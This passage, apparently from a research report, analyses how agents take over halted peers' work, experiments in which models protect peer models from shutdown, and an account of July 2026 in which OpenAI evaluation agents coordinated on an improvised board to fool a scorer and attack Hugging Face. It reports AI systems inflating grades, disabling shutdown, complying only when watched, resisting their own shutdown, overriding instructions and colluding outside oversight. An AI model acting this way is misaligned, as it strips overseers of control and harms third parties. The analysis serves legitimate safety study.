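This group is not dynamically safely interruptible, because B's estimate for only writing depends on how often the principal halts A. If B discards the days with interruptions, the estimate returns to about 10 and B only writes, so halting A leaves the report unfinished. Discarding those days is the repair by El Mhamdi and colleagues, and in this case it removes the learned takeover completely.

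Now suppose B can check at noon whether the data are there. If they are missing, gathering them is worth 6 and leaving them is worth 0. B can learn these values even if A is never interrupted, because A sometimes does nothing while exploring. If that happens on 5% of days, B sees missing data on about 50 days in 1,000. If the principal also halts A on half of the days and B discards those days, about 25 days with missing data remain, and B learns the same values from them. B learns to gather the data whenever they are missing, so it takes over when the principal halts A.

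The definition permits this takeover, and its first condition helps produce it. Agents that try every joint action in every state will experience what happens when a partner leaves its work undone and will learn how best to respond.

An agent that sees everyone's actions can also learn to take over. If B keeps a value for every joint action, it learns the four figures in the table, which are correct however often the principal halts A. If B assumes that A will do its part of the best joint action, B only writes. But B will gather the data if it can see that A is idle before choosing, or if it predicts A's behaviour from past days and the principal has halted A on more than 40% of them. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise the problem with prediction and suggest that, for agents that predict others' behaviour, the second condition should cover everything the policy depends on, not just the Q-values.

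Experiments have produced both kinds of takeover. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, trained two simulated agents to touch two buttons on a grid. Each agent observed only its own position. When one agent broke down after training without breakdowns, the other touched the nearer button and then wandered. When training had included occasional breakdowns, the remaining agent touched both buttons. This matches the case in which B cannot see A, and discarding the episodes with breakdowns would have removed the experience from which the agent learned to take over. The experiment used one fixed layout, so it does not show how often agents learn this.

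In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect readings from ground sensors. Each drone observed the nearest sensors that still held data and the nearest working teammates. Team size varied from one to eight between missions, but no drone failed during a mission in the main training run. When the researchers later made drones fail at random, the team still collected all the data in 99.66% of missions, compared with 99.60% without failures.

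Many of those missions may have had few failures, but in a harsher test, success still stayed high when teams of five lost all but one drone after the first step. A policy trained only on teams of five got much worse as failures became more frequent. The drones therefore learned to cover for lost teammates by working in teams of different sizes, and their training included no interrupted missions to discard. Each result comes from a single training run in a simulator.

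Some researchers deliberately train agents to take over from one another. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) add a program that learns which agent to disrupt, and when, to do the most damage. The other agents learn to cope with the disruptions. A designer who wants a reliable team therefore has a reason to keep, and even create, the experience that the repair for safe interruptibility discards.

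### Unbiased learning does not leave the task undone

Whether interruptions bias learning and whether the halted agent's work stays undone are separate matters, and all four combinations can occur.

| Case | Do interruptions bias learning? | Does the halted agent's work stay undone? |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse robot learns to stay inside | Yes | Yes |
| B cannot see A's work and learns from every day | Yes, if the principal halts A often | No |
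| B cannot see A's work and discards interrupted days | No | Yes |
| B can see missing data and discards interrupted days | No | No |

Safe interruptibility concerns only the middle column. In the last row, B learns exactly what it would have learned without interruptions, but a stop meant to end the report still fails.

Discarding interrupted days also removes the experience B needs to learn to leave the data alone after a stop. The principal could instead include in the state B sees whether the report has been cancelled, and reward B for leaving cancelled work unfinished. As with the shutdown button, she would then have to balance the rewards so that the agents gain nothing by causing or preventing a cancellation.

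Orseau and Armstrong say that an agent facing planned interruptions, such as one every night at 2 a.m., should prepare so that its tasks suffer as little as possible. They thought such interruptions might need a completely different solution. In a group, one natural preparation is to hand the work to a peer.

### Agents built on language models

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend these theorems to agents built on language models. Three recent papers discuss interruption, but not whether being stopped during training changes what a model learns to do. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests how well models cope with time limits and new information in the middle of an answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents whose users add to, revise or withdraw a request during a task. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026),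 agents decide when to cut one another off to save costs.

The theorems do not carry over directly to language models because they assume a finite table of states that the agents visit repeatedly. A language model rarely sees the same long conversation twice, and because it uses a neural network, learning from one situation also changes its behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and warned that a network might fit too closely to the states that interruptions push agents into. Mguni and colleagues also note that their guarantees for teams with faulty members do not extend directly to deep networks.

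Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make actions that led to high rewards more likely. One of these, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If a halted attempt scores zero, attempts that avoided the halt will tend to score above average, and training will reinforce whatever helped them avoid it. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are easy to make safely interruptible.

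Discarding halted attempts would not be a safe fix here, because GRPO scores whole attempts rather than single steps. Suppose a shortcut works half the time, and the principal halts the agent whenever it goes wrong. If the developer discards every halted attempt, only the successes remain, and the shortcut appears to work every time. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoided this kind of bias by assuming that interruptions do not depend on the result of an action.

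Language models can learn to continue interrupted work. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train pairs of agents on mathematics problems. A generator wrote an answer, and an evaluator either accepted it or sent it back. Both agents' reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and a length limit cut off long attempts. The evaluator learned to send back most of these unfinished attempts, and the generator learned to complete them on its next turn. With a medium-sized model and separately trained roles, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for a model trained alone and given one attempt.

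This was closer to a restart than a takeover, because the same generator finished the work and the interruption came from a length limit rather than a principal's order. But the two agents learned to restart unfinished work because their shared reward depended on the final answer. If the researchers had discarded every attempt that the limit cut off, the agents would have lost the experience they learned this from.

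A shared reward can also concentrate work in one agent even when no agent is interrupted. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a pair in which one agent planned and the other was supposed to carry out the reasoning. After training, the second agent often just summarised or copied the planner's output, and the planner did almost all the work. The researchers traced this partly to a training formula that favoured exchanges with fewer turns. Halting the second agent would probably do little to stop the task.

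Even a perfect extension of the theorems would cover only what agents learn in training. A language model can also adapt to what it reads during a task, without any change to its weights. If the model reads in a shared log that another agent has stopped halfway through a job, it may finish that job even if no agent was interrupted during the model's training.

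## Agents that protect a peer from shutdown

A model can finish another agent's job after that agent has been halted. It can also act earlier, to keep its principal from halting the other agent. Researchers call it peer-preservation when one model prevents or hinders the shutdown of another.

### What task incentives predict

The formula for an agent's gain from resisting its own stop also works for a stop aimed at a peer, except that the agent now stands to lose only *m*, the peer's marginal contribution to a task that the agent wants done. Let *r* be the chance that protecting the peer works, *c* the cost of trying, and *q* the chance that a third agent takes over the peer's work. The gain from protecting the peer is

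*r*(1 − *q*)*m* − *c*.

The table applies this to the research report worth 10, with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 1.

| The agent and its peer | What the peer adds (*m*) | Gain from protecting, no third agent | Gain if a third agent takes over 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 8 | 3 | −0.6 |
| The peer can write the full report, the agent only a shorter one | 4 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Full substitutes | 0 | −1 | −1 |
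| No shared task | 0 | −1 | −1 |

An agent that cares only about its task should therefore protect a peer whose work it needs if nobody else is likely to do that work. It should let the principal halt a peer whose work the agent can fully take over, unless it expects to be halted itself and wants a successor. With these numbers, the agent should protect a full substitute if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the principal will halt it too.

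If a peer neither shares an agent's task nor could take it over, protecting that peer leaves the agent worse off, so the protection needs an explanation other than the agent's own benefit.

### Six office tasks and a trusted colleague

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave models office tasks that would lead to a peer model's shutdown if done properly, and did not tell the models to protect the peer. They tested OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

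The group's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, uses the same basic set-up and describes it in detail. In six scenarios, each model works as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain.

| Assigned task | What threatens the peer | How the agent can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's financial results | Its losses call for a C, which triggers shutdown | Give a better grade |
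| Score 20 of the peer's answers | Its true average is below the required minimum | Inflate the scores |
| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Disable the shutdown |
| Score the answers and carry out the shutdown, sometimes unwatched | The same | Comply only when watched |
| Move recent files off a server that is about to close | The peer's weights are too old to qualify | Move them anyway |
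| Clear a server's disk | The peer's weights are on it | Save them elsewhere |

The agent learns about the peer from a memory file summarising 47 rounds of games that the two supposedly played over four weeks. In one game, a player sends part of its money to its partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. A "good" peer sent 80–90% of its money and returned a fair share, which helped earn it a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. A "bad" peer sent 10–20% and scored 2.1, and a neutral one scored 5.2.

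The researchers used games unrelated to the office task so that the agent would have less reason to think it will need the peer's help. This makes *m* in the formula close to zero. Protecting the peer also means doing the assigned task wrongly, which raises *c*. An agent that cared only about its task would protect neither the good peer nor the bad one.

To measure how often models inflated grades and scores because of the shutdown policy, the researchers subtracted the rate in a version that did not mention shutdown. If a model inflated the score in 60% of runs with the policy and 20% without it, they would count 40 percentage points. In the scenario run with and without monitoring, they subtracted the rate when the model believed people were watching. But for disabling the shutdown and saving the weights, they reported the raw rate and tested only whether it was above zero. Those raw rates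 alone don't show whether a model acted out of concern for the peer or from a habit of changing settings or backing up large files.

### How often the models protected a peer

All eight models protected peers in at least some of these ways. They did so more often for cooperative peers, at rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's weights in up to 97%.

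The researchers had the models reason on a scratchpad and told them that nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its peer. Gemini 3 Pro made up elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and wrote that this would raise the peer's score above the threshold.

The models also gave some protection to bad peers, which had cheated the agent for weeks, so loyalty to a partner cannot explain it. The rate of protection for bad peers roughly measures how much protection does not depend on a friendly history.

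### Refusing openly

Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task instead of sabotaging it. According to Kahn, it called the peer's shutdown "unethical" and "harmful", argued that the peer deserved an appeals process, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of going ahead. Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said she did not know why this model objected openly when others acted covertly.

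Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, argues that open refusal serves oversight better than only appearing to comply, because the operator hears the objection and can reconsider or revise the order. Dietrich concedes that a model which overrides explicit instructions on its own ethical grounds is less corrigible.

How much a refusal matters depends on whether the principal has another way to halt the peer. If she can do it herself, she loses a few minutes, but if she has left shutdowns to agents that all refuse, the peer keeps running, although she knows that it is. How much covert protection matters also depends on whether she has another way, because in all these scenarios another agent's actions determine whether the peer is shut down. The experiments provide little evidence about a principal who chooses which agents to halt and halts them herself.

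In the scenario where the agent has to carry out the shutdown, the main measure excludes refusals, so a model that refused every time would score zero for covert resistance even though it never shut down a peer.

### Self-protection when there is a peer

Most models also resisted their own shutdown more when they knew of a peer. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it had a peer and in 1% when it had none. Gemini 3 Flash justified resisting by saying that its own shutdown would leave its peer without a partner.

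Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found the same effect in a separate experiment. It had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 make shutdown decisions about themselves, with and without a peer present, and about a peer. Self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash when a peer was present. Yang sorts the four models into those that strategically override the shutdown, those that refuse on principle, and those that comply fully, so the behaviour is not universal, at least in this simpler test.

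The argument about ready substitutes predicts the opposite: an agent resists less when another can carry on its work. The experiments by Potter and colleagues do not refute this, because they give the agent no indication that its peer would take over. But a principal who adds a second agent to make the first easier to halt may get more resistance from the first. A model that accepts shutdown when tested alone should therefore also be tested with a peer present.

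### Changing one feature at a time

The follow-up by Potter's group varies the original set-up. If models protect the peer just as often without a feature, that feature cannot explain why they protect it.

| Change to the set-up | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent software in place of the researchers' own | The test software caused the behaviour |
| Explicit instructions to do the task as written | The model misunderstood what the company wanted |
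| The name of the model's real developer in place of OpenBrain | The model was playing a part in an obvious fiction |
| A peer from another model family, or an invented one | The model treats the peer as a copy of itself |
| Past small talk in place of trust games | The trust scores hinted at what the model should do |
| No text encouraging initiative | The prompt invited the model to take liberties |
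| A customer database in place of the peer's weights | The model is careful with any valuable file |
| A choice between saving the peer's weights and a person's files | The model protects the peer only when no person loses by it |

The behaviour persisted after the first change. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently saved the peer's weights when it ran in Gemini CLI, a program that companies use to build agents. In the two examples the researchers published, the agent saved the peer against instructions but openly told the user so in its closing message. It gave the peer's high trust score as its reason in one example and "continuity" in the other.

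In one version of the explicit instructions, company policy states that the weights are no longer needed and that all files on the server are due for permanent deletion. In another, the user forbids the agent to move any file between servers "under any circumstances". This variation matters because clear instructions were enough to make Gemini 2.5 Pro accept its own shutdown in every run of the Google DeepMind experiment. If an agent still saved the peer, confusion about the instructions could not explain it.

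Song told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of finishing the task, unlike those in some earlier shutdown tests. But the standard prompt told the agent to make a plan, take as much time as it liked and act without asking for permission. A model might treat that as permission to go beyond its instructions, so the version without this text is useful.

The variation with a human partner gives the agent equal reason to be loyal to its peer and to an employee called Sarah Chen, since it has a trust score of 9.5 with each. The agent has to clear a server and has room to save only one of two large files, the peer's weights or a file of Chen's. Chen's file contains either her research data or her visa, tax and benefits documents, depending on the version. Some agents avoided the choice by making room for both files, so the researchers added a version that prevented this. In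 one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company was keeping to meet record-keeping rules.

That single run is hard to explain as a general reluctance to delete valuable files. The database control tests this explanation properly by replacing the weights with a customer database that is slightly larger and more than a year newer. The policy again states that the file is no longer needed. If models were only being careful with valuable data, they should save the database at least as often as the weights.

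If models copied the database less often than a peer's weights, it could be because they care more about a peer than about data, or because they hesitate to copy customer records for privacy reasons that do not apply to weights. A better comparison would use the weights of a model that the agent has never dealt with.

### A replication with human colleagues

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, retested five of the original models on the kinds of behaviour for which Potter and colleagues had found significant effects. In most scenarios, the models again protected a peer more when its history was better. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates.

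The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues then reran that model in their original set-up and also got results that differed from those they had published. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, and the 99.7% figure describes one model at one time.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who had the same history of games and would be fired for a low score. The four models tested this way did not protect AI peers significantly more or less than humans. A check of the models' reports confirmed that they had correctly identified whether they were grading a person or an AI system. The lack of a significant difference counts against the idea that AI systems have a special solidarity with one another. It also means that the problem extends beyond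 shutdown to any task where an honest assessment would hurt someone.

The replication compared five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). Smaller versions tended to protect peers more, though protection did not fall steadily as size increased. If peer-preservation depended on sophisticated scheming, larger models should show more of it. The smallest version often failed to read its memory file, so the researchers added a reminder, which raised the share of runs in which it read the file from about 46% to 99%.

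More reasoning increased protection of peers in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.2, and made no consistent difference in the newer Kimi K3. But in the upgrade tests of Migliarini and colleagues, more reasoning reduced the bias towards self-preservation. When Kimi K2.5 saved a peer's weights, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead, so misunderstanding was rarely the cause in that model.

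The replication also tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, after each of three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of protection changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points. But the rate of saving weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of complying only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tracked only the saving of weights would have concluded that training had fixed most of the problem. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may develop differently.

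### Agents with nothing to finish

In autumn 2026, German media reported a study by researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. Its main result was that agents across 17 models sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which draws on the technology site Golem.de.

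Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) names Thilo Hagendorff of Stuttgart as one of the researchers and reports that 38% of agents sabotaged their own shutdown. According to etailment, however, 38% is the share of runs in which an agent sabotaged a partner's shutdown.

The researchers deliberately gave the agents no task that a shutdown could interrupt and told them only to explore their surroundings. This removes the task incentive more completely than the trust games do, because an agent without a task cannot need a peer's help to finish one.

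Sabotage was more frequent when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more final, and less frequent when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. Potter and colleagues found that a peer's history had a matching effect. An explicit ban reduced sabotage but did not end it. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced sabotage considerably across the models.

Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped the sabotage almost completely. Sabotage rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. All six of Potter and colleagues' scenarios are of this second kind, because the agent's own work decides what happens to the peer. A busy agent with no part in a peer's shutdown may therefore be much less likely to interfere than the agents behind either set of headline figures. An agent whose job is to assess or manage other agents poses a greater risk.

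Reports of the study differ on what the agents had to do. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which cites the newspaper Bild, describes agents assigned to monitor another system and switch it off if necessary. If that applied to the main experiment, some of the sabotage was disobedience to a direct assignment, and the 38.3% rate would be less surprising because a shutdown-related task strongly raises the rate.

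### Loyalty, role-play and caution

Kahn lists several possible explanations from Potter's group: role-playing, patterns copied from training data, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, and perhaps a real motive to preserve peers. Song said the team did not know which was right.

John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai was not surprised by the results. He told Axios, in *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, that models learn from human data and that "humans are protective by default". According to AOinform, the Stuttgart and Oxford researchers also attribute the behaviour to patterns of conduct and argument in the training data. One of their agents compared shutting down another system to killing if it destroyed that system's memory or identity. The replication also supports this explanation, since a model that copied human loyalty would have no reason to favour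 AI colleagues over human ones.

Imitation explains peer-preservation but does not make it harmless. A principal who cannot halt an agent because another agent is blocking her has the same problem whether or not the blocking agent copied its loyalty from novels. The explanation is more useful for predicting when the behaviour will occur, because copied loyalty should depend on the cues that move people, such as a shared history or the finality of a death. Both of these cues affected the rates of peer-preservation.

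Other critics object to language that treats models as people. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks it is more robust to conclude that "models are just doing weird things" and to try to understand them better. Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive and that "peer-preservation" names an outcome. Song adds that the practical consequences are the same whatever the mechanism. Potter's reply is a fair answer to the objection about language, but it does not address the objection that the outcome may occur only in staged experiments.

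The scenario is obviously staged. An agent reads a glowing account of one colleague in its memory, then receives a task that will end that colleague's existence. A model trained on stories could easily infer what should happen next. Changing the company's name does little to prevent this inference, because the plot stays the same. The version with small talk does more, since chats about monsoons and galaxies don't suggest a particular ending.

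Models may also have noticed that they were in a test. In 16 runs with ordinary agent software, the agent inspected the file of supposed weights and found that it was almost all zeros. In two of these runs, it also found the script that faked the file's size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result. Recognising a test could raise or lower the rates, because a model might behave better than usual or might play along with the apparent plot.

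How often a single agent fails to comply with an order to stop can depend heavily on the setting. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such orders into recorded work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of cases on one set of programming tasks and in 11.7% on another. Six scenarios at one imaginary company are therefore a weak basis for estimating how often models protect peers elsewhere.

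Biyani and colleagues also had two language models judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Transcripts built from standard benchmarks averaged 0.95 and 0.98. Those built from real developers' sessions averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use, which averaged 0.81. Peer experiments built from such sessions would answer the objection that the tests are artificial better than any change to the OpenBrain story.

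A narrower objection is that the models were being cautious about deleting valuable files. This could explain why they saved weights in some cases, and in one published example the agent called the peer's weights "critical" before saving them. It cannot explain why models inflated scores or disabled shutdowns, or why they did more for peers with a friendly history.

An overly broad idea of harm fits more of the evidence. It would cover bad peers and human employees as well as good peers, and it matches the reasons Claude Haiku 4.5 gave for refusing. It would also explain why agents interfered less when shutdown seemed routine. A friendly history with a peer would then add to an existing reluctance. Kahn points out another possible influence on Claude. The document Anthropic uses to guide the model's behaviour describes the company's efforts to preserve the weights of its old models, although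 it does not ask Claude to protect other systems.

### A peer that nobody replaces

None of the scenarios in the original study or the follow-up includes a substitute for the peer. Under the company's policy, a low-scoring agent will be removed from service, but the policy doesn't specify who will do its work. The replication kept these scenarios, and Yang varied only whose shutdown was at stake and whether a peer was present. According to etailment's description, the Stuttgart and Oxford study involved no work for a substitute to take over.

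The experiments show that models protect peers even when their task gives them no reason to, but not whether they would still do so if they knew another agent was ready to replace the peer. A test could vary both whether the agent needs the peer's work and whether a replacement is available.

| Situation | An agent that cares only about its own task | An agent that cares about this particular peer |
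|---|---|---|
| It needs the peer's work, and no replacement is ready | Protects | Protects |
| It needs the peer's work, and a replacement is ready | Does not protect | Protects |
| It does not need the peer's work, and no replacement is ready | Does not protect | Protects |
| It does not need the peer's work, and a replacement is ready | Does not protect | Protects |

The existing experiments belong in the third row. If agents protect the peer less in the fourth row than in the third, that would suggest a third kind of agent, one that worries about the people who rely on the peer. A principal could reduce such an agent's resistance by announcing who will take over.

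If protection continued in the fourth row, redundancy and loyalty would both make the task harder for her to stop. Suppose a peer blocks half of her attempts to halt an agent, and a substitute takes over in 90% of the cases where she succeeds. Her order would then end the task only 5% of the time.

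## Work that passed from one agent to another: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Researchers chose the agents and wrote the scenario in the peer-preservation experiments, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had planned. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but between July 8 and 13 about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates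 AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any secret string without solving the task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method. They set out together to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. The agents could substitute for one another in this shared project, but no agent could pass another's assigned task for it, because OpenAI scored each agent's task separately.

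The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked. They estimate that the agents in these transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. But they had only six days at OpenAI, and they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught several errors in this analysis and expect that others remain. They also suspect that it made the agents' coordination sound more impressive than it was, which is a reason to be cautious about any account of a smooth handover. For the most important handovers, though, the investigators reproduce the agents' own messages.

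### A successor with a larger budget

Each agent had a limited budget, so it could foresee the end of its own run. About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent introduced itself there. It had the same task as the board's founder but much more budget left, and it asked for the founder's full notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research", and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer read the file and decided it did not need to repeat a check the founder had already made.

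It then divided the work of fooling the scorer among hundreds of other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point worked on something that led back to the founder's successor.

Nobody had halted the founder, which was still running experiments that afternoon, so this was not yet a takeover. But the founder had already arranged a successor, and once the successor had the notes, halting the founder would have done little to slow the project.

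But the founder's motive differed from the one in the earlier argument about successors. An agent in that argument wants its own task finished, whereas the handover did nothing for the founder's score. OpenAI traces the cooperation to training in which its models work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to improvised channels. If so, an agent may arrange a successor because it has learned to share its work, without considering what it would lose by being stopped.

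### A job whose owner fell silent

One team of agents kept a file it needed in a shared store and had a rule that only one member, B, should write there. The file disappeared and B did not answer. A teammate, D, tested its own copy but hesitated to restore the file because that would break the rule. D recalled that another agent had once waited for a while and then stepped in. D announced a countdown, received no objection and put its copy in place. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and wrote that it would keep watch and make no changes itself.

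Parker's robots also took over when a teammate fell silent, but they followed a rule she had written into their software, while D worked out its rule from a precedent. D did not know why B was silent, so it would probably have taken over even if OpenAI had halted B on purpose. Its countdown would have given a person some time to object, if anyone had been reading the board. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead.

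Agents also took over whole projects from one another. One agent tried and failed to set up automatic records of the sudden resets that kept hitting the agents' working environments, and another got them running. An attempt to learn about the scorer lapsed after some early trials on July 9, but the founder's successor later read the reports of those trials and appointed new agents to continue. A principal who checked in between might have concluded that the work had ended because hardly any agent was pursuing it, even though the reports on the board were enough to restart it.

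### A new board within two days

Before the board of July 8, agents in training runs had been leaving one another messages in the same shared service since May. On June 27, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down on July 4. Security staff then discovered that agents had gained unauthorised control of it, took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. On July 6 they started a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not realise how significant the board was. The erasure was a side effect of the repair, so it is not evidence of how well a deliberate attempt to end the communication would have worked.

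OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7. The first transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined begin around 21:00 UTC that day. By 17:00 the next day, agents were exchanging messages again, using a different method. That night another agent started what became the main board, unaware that others had already started one.

These agents could not have read the erased messages, but they ran mostly on a model that had been in training while the old board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. After the repair, they still had unsolvable tasks and a shared service. The project resumed without a handover because new runs of the same model met the same problem and produced the same solution. Erasing the board was like halting workers without changing whatever produces their replacements.

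It's hard to tell how much the training mattered. Agents on the new board also came up with the same ideas independently. Two invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing of the first. Agents built on the same model may think alike, in which case agents built on a model with no experience of message boards might have started one too. Nobody has reported running the same evaluation with such a model.

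### Runs that agents gave up for the group

Some of the research required an agent to risk or end its own run. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not watch the scorer. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had finished, although a fault in the arrangement could make them fail. Others agreed to bring down their own target program to see what would replace it. If nothing did, they would be unable to restore the program and would almost certainly fail their task.

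The founder's successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. Many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the secret string too early. One agent with a very large budget worried that ending its run "forfeits our chance", but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects were probably close to zero anyway. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A peer told it that the result would save hundreds of others, and it appears to have given in, though the investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

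A Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes a dispute over whether these sacrifices were real or whether agents that expected to fail had nothing to lose. It argues that they were real, citing some agents' written statements that they were giving something up.

A small calculation shows why the volunteers' choices can't settle this. Suppose an agent thinks it has a chance *p* of passing its own task, and that its experiment would raise the chance of each of 300 peers by one percentage point, or three extra passes on average. If it values a peer's pass at *w* times its own, it should end its run when 3*w* is greater than *p*.

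| Agent's own chance of passing (*p*) | Weight on a peer's pass (*w*) needed to end the run |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1/6 |
| 10% | More than 1/30 |
| 2% | More than 1/150 |

An agent that believes it is already disqualified has little to lose by volunteering, so it may volunteer even if it cares about its peers only very slightly. The volunteers seem to have cared about their peers somewhat, but most had too little at stake for their choice to show how much. The agent that first proposed the scoring experiments had more to lose, and it removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its task too high.

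OpenAI would probably have met little resistance if it had tried to halt one of the volunteers, but halting one would not have slowed the project. Runs that ended even helped the project. When one volunteer finished on July 11, its experiment returned part of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to plan better experiments. When another agent tried a risky way of forcing a reset and never reported back, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

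These agents gave up their runs to benefit the project, so they might still have resisted an order from OpenAI to end it.

### Orders from other agents

The agents often stopped when a peer told them to. They used labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared resources and avoid interfering with one another. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as a form of manipulation, and the first dropped it. But the system was far from reliable, and some agents complained that others were ignoring their holds.

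A peer could also get an agent to resume after it had chosen to stop. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not authorise this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the second had no more right than the first to permit the attack.

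Some agents refused to take part, including one that concluded from the messages that the activity was malicious. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack took off joined in. A refusal has much the same effect on the group as halting one agent, because it removes only that agent's contribution. Hundreds of others were ready to do the same work, so the attack did not depend on any one of them. A refusal could have done more if the agent had also warned somebody. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried.

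### The halt of July 12

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously. The eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. The board was already much quieter when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

Nobody has established why the agents stopped. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, because the agents came from two batches with different starting times and had not discussed any shared limit that was about to expire. The researchers did not check this against the ends of the transcripts. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests a crash, or a researcher who ended the evaluation to free up computing power, and notes that OpenAI has not said it shut the agents down. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, so the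 stop was not aimed at the attack. The stop was also not a controlled test, so other explanations for the fall in activity need checking.

| Explanation for the fall | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents halted at once | Most projects on the board shrank after the halt | The cause of the halt is unknown, and other things changed in the same days |
| The attack produced nothing useful about the scorer | The founder's successor seemed to lose interest when searches found no link to the agents' targets | Projects that had nothing to do with Hugging Face shrank as well |
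| Budgets ran out | Every agent's budget was limited | Agents with different starting times stopped together |
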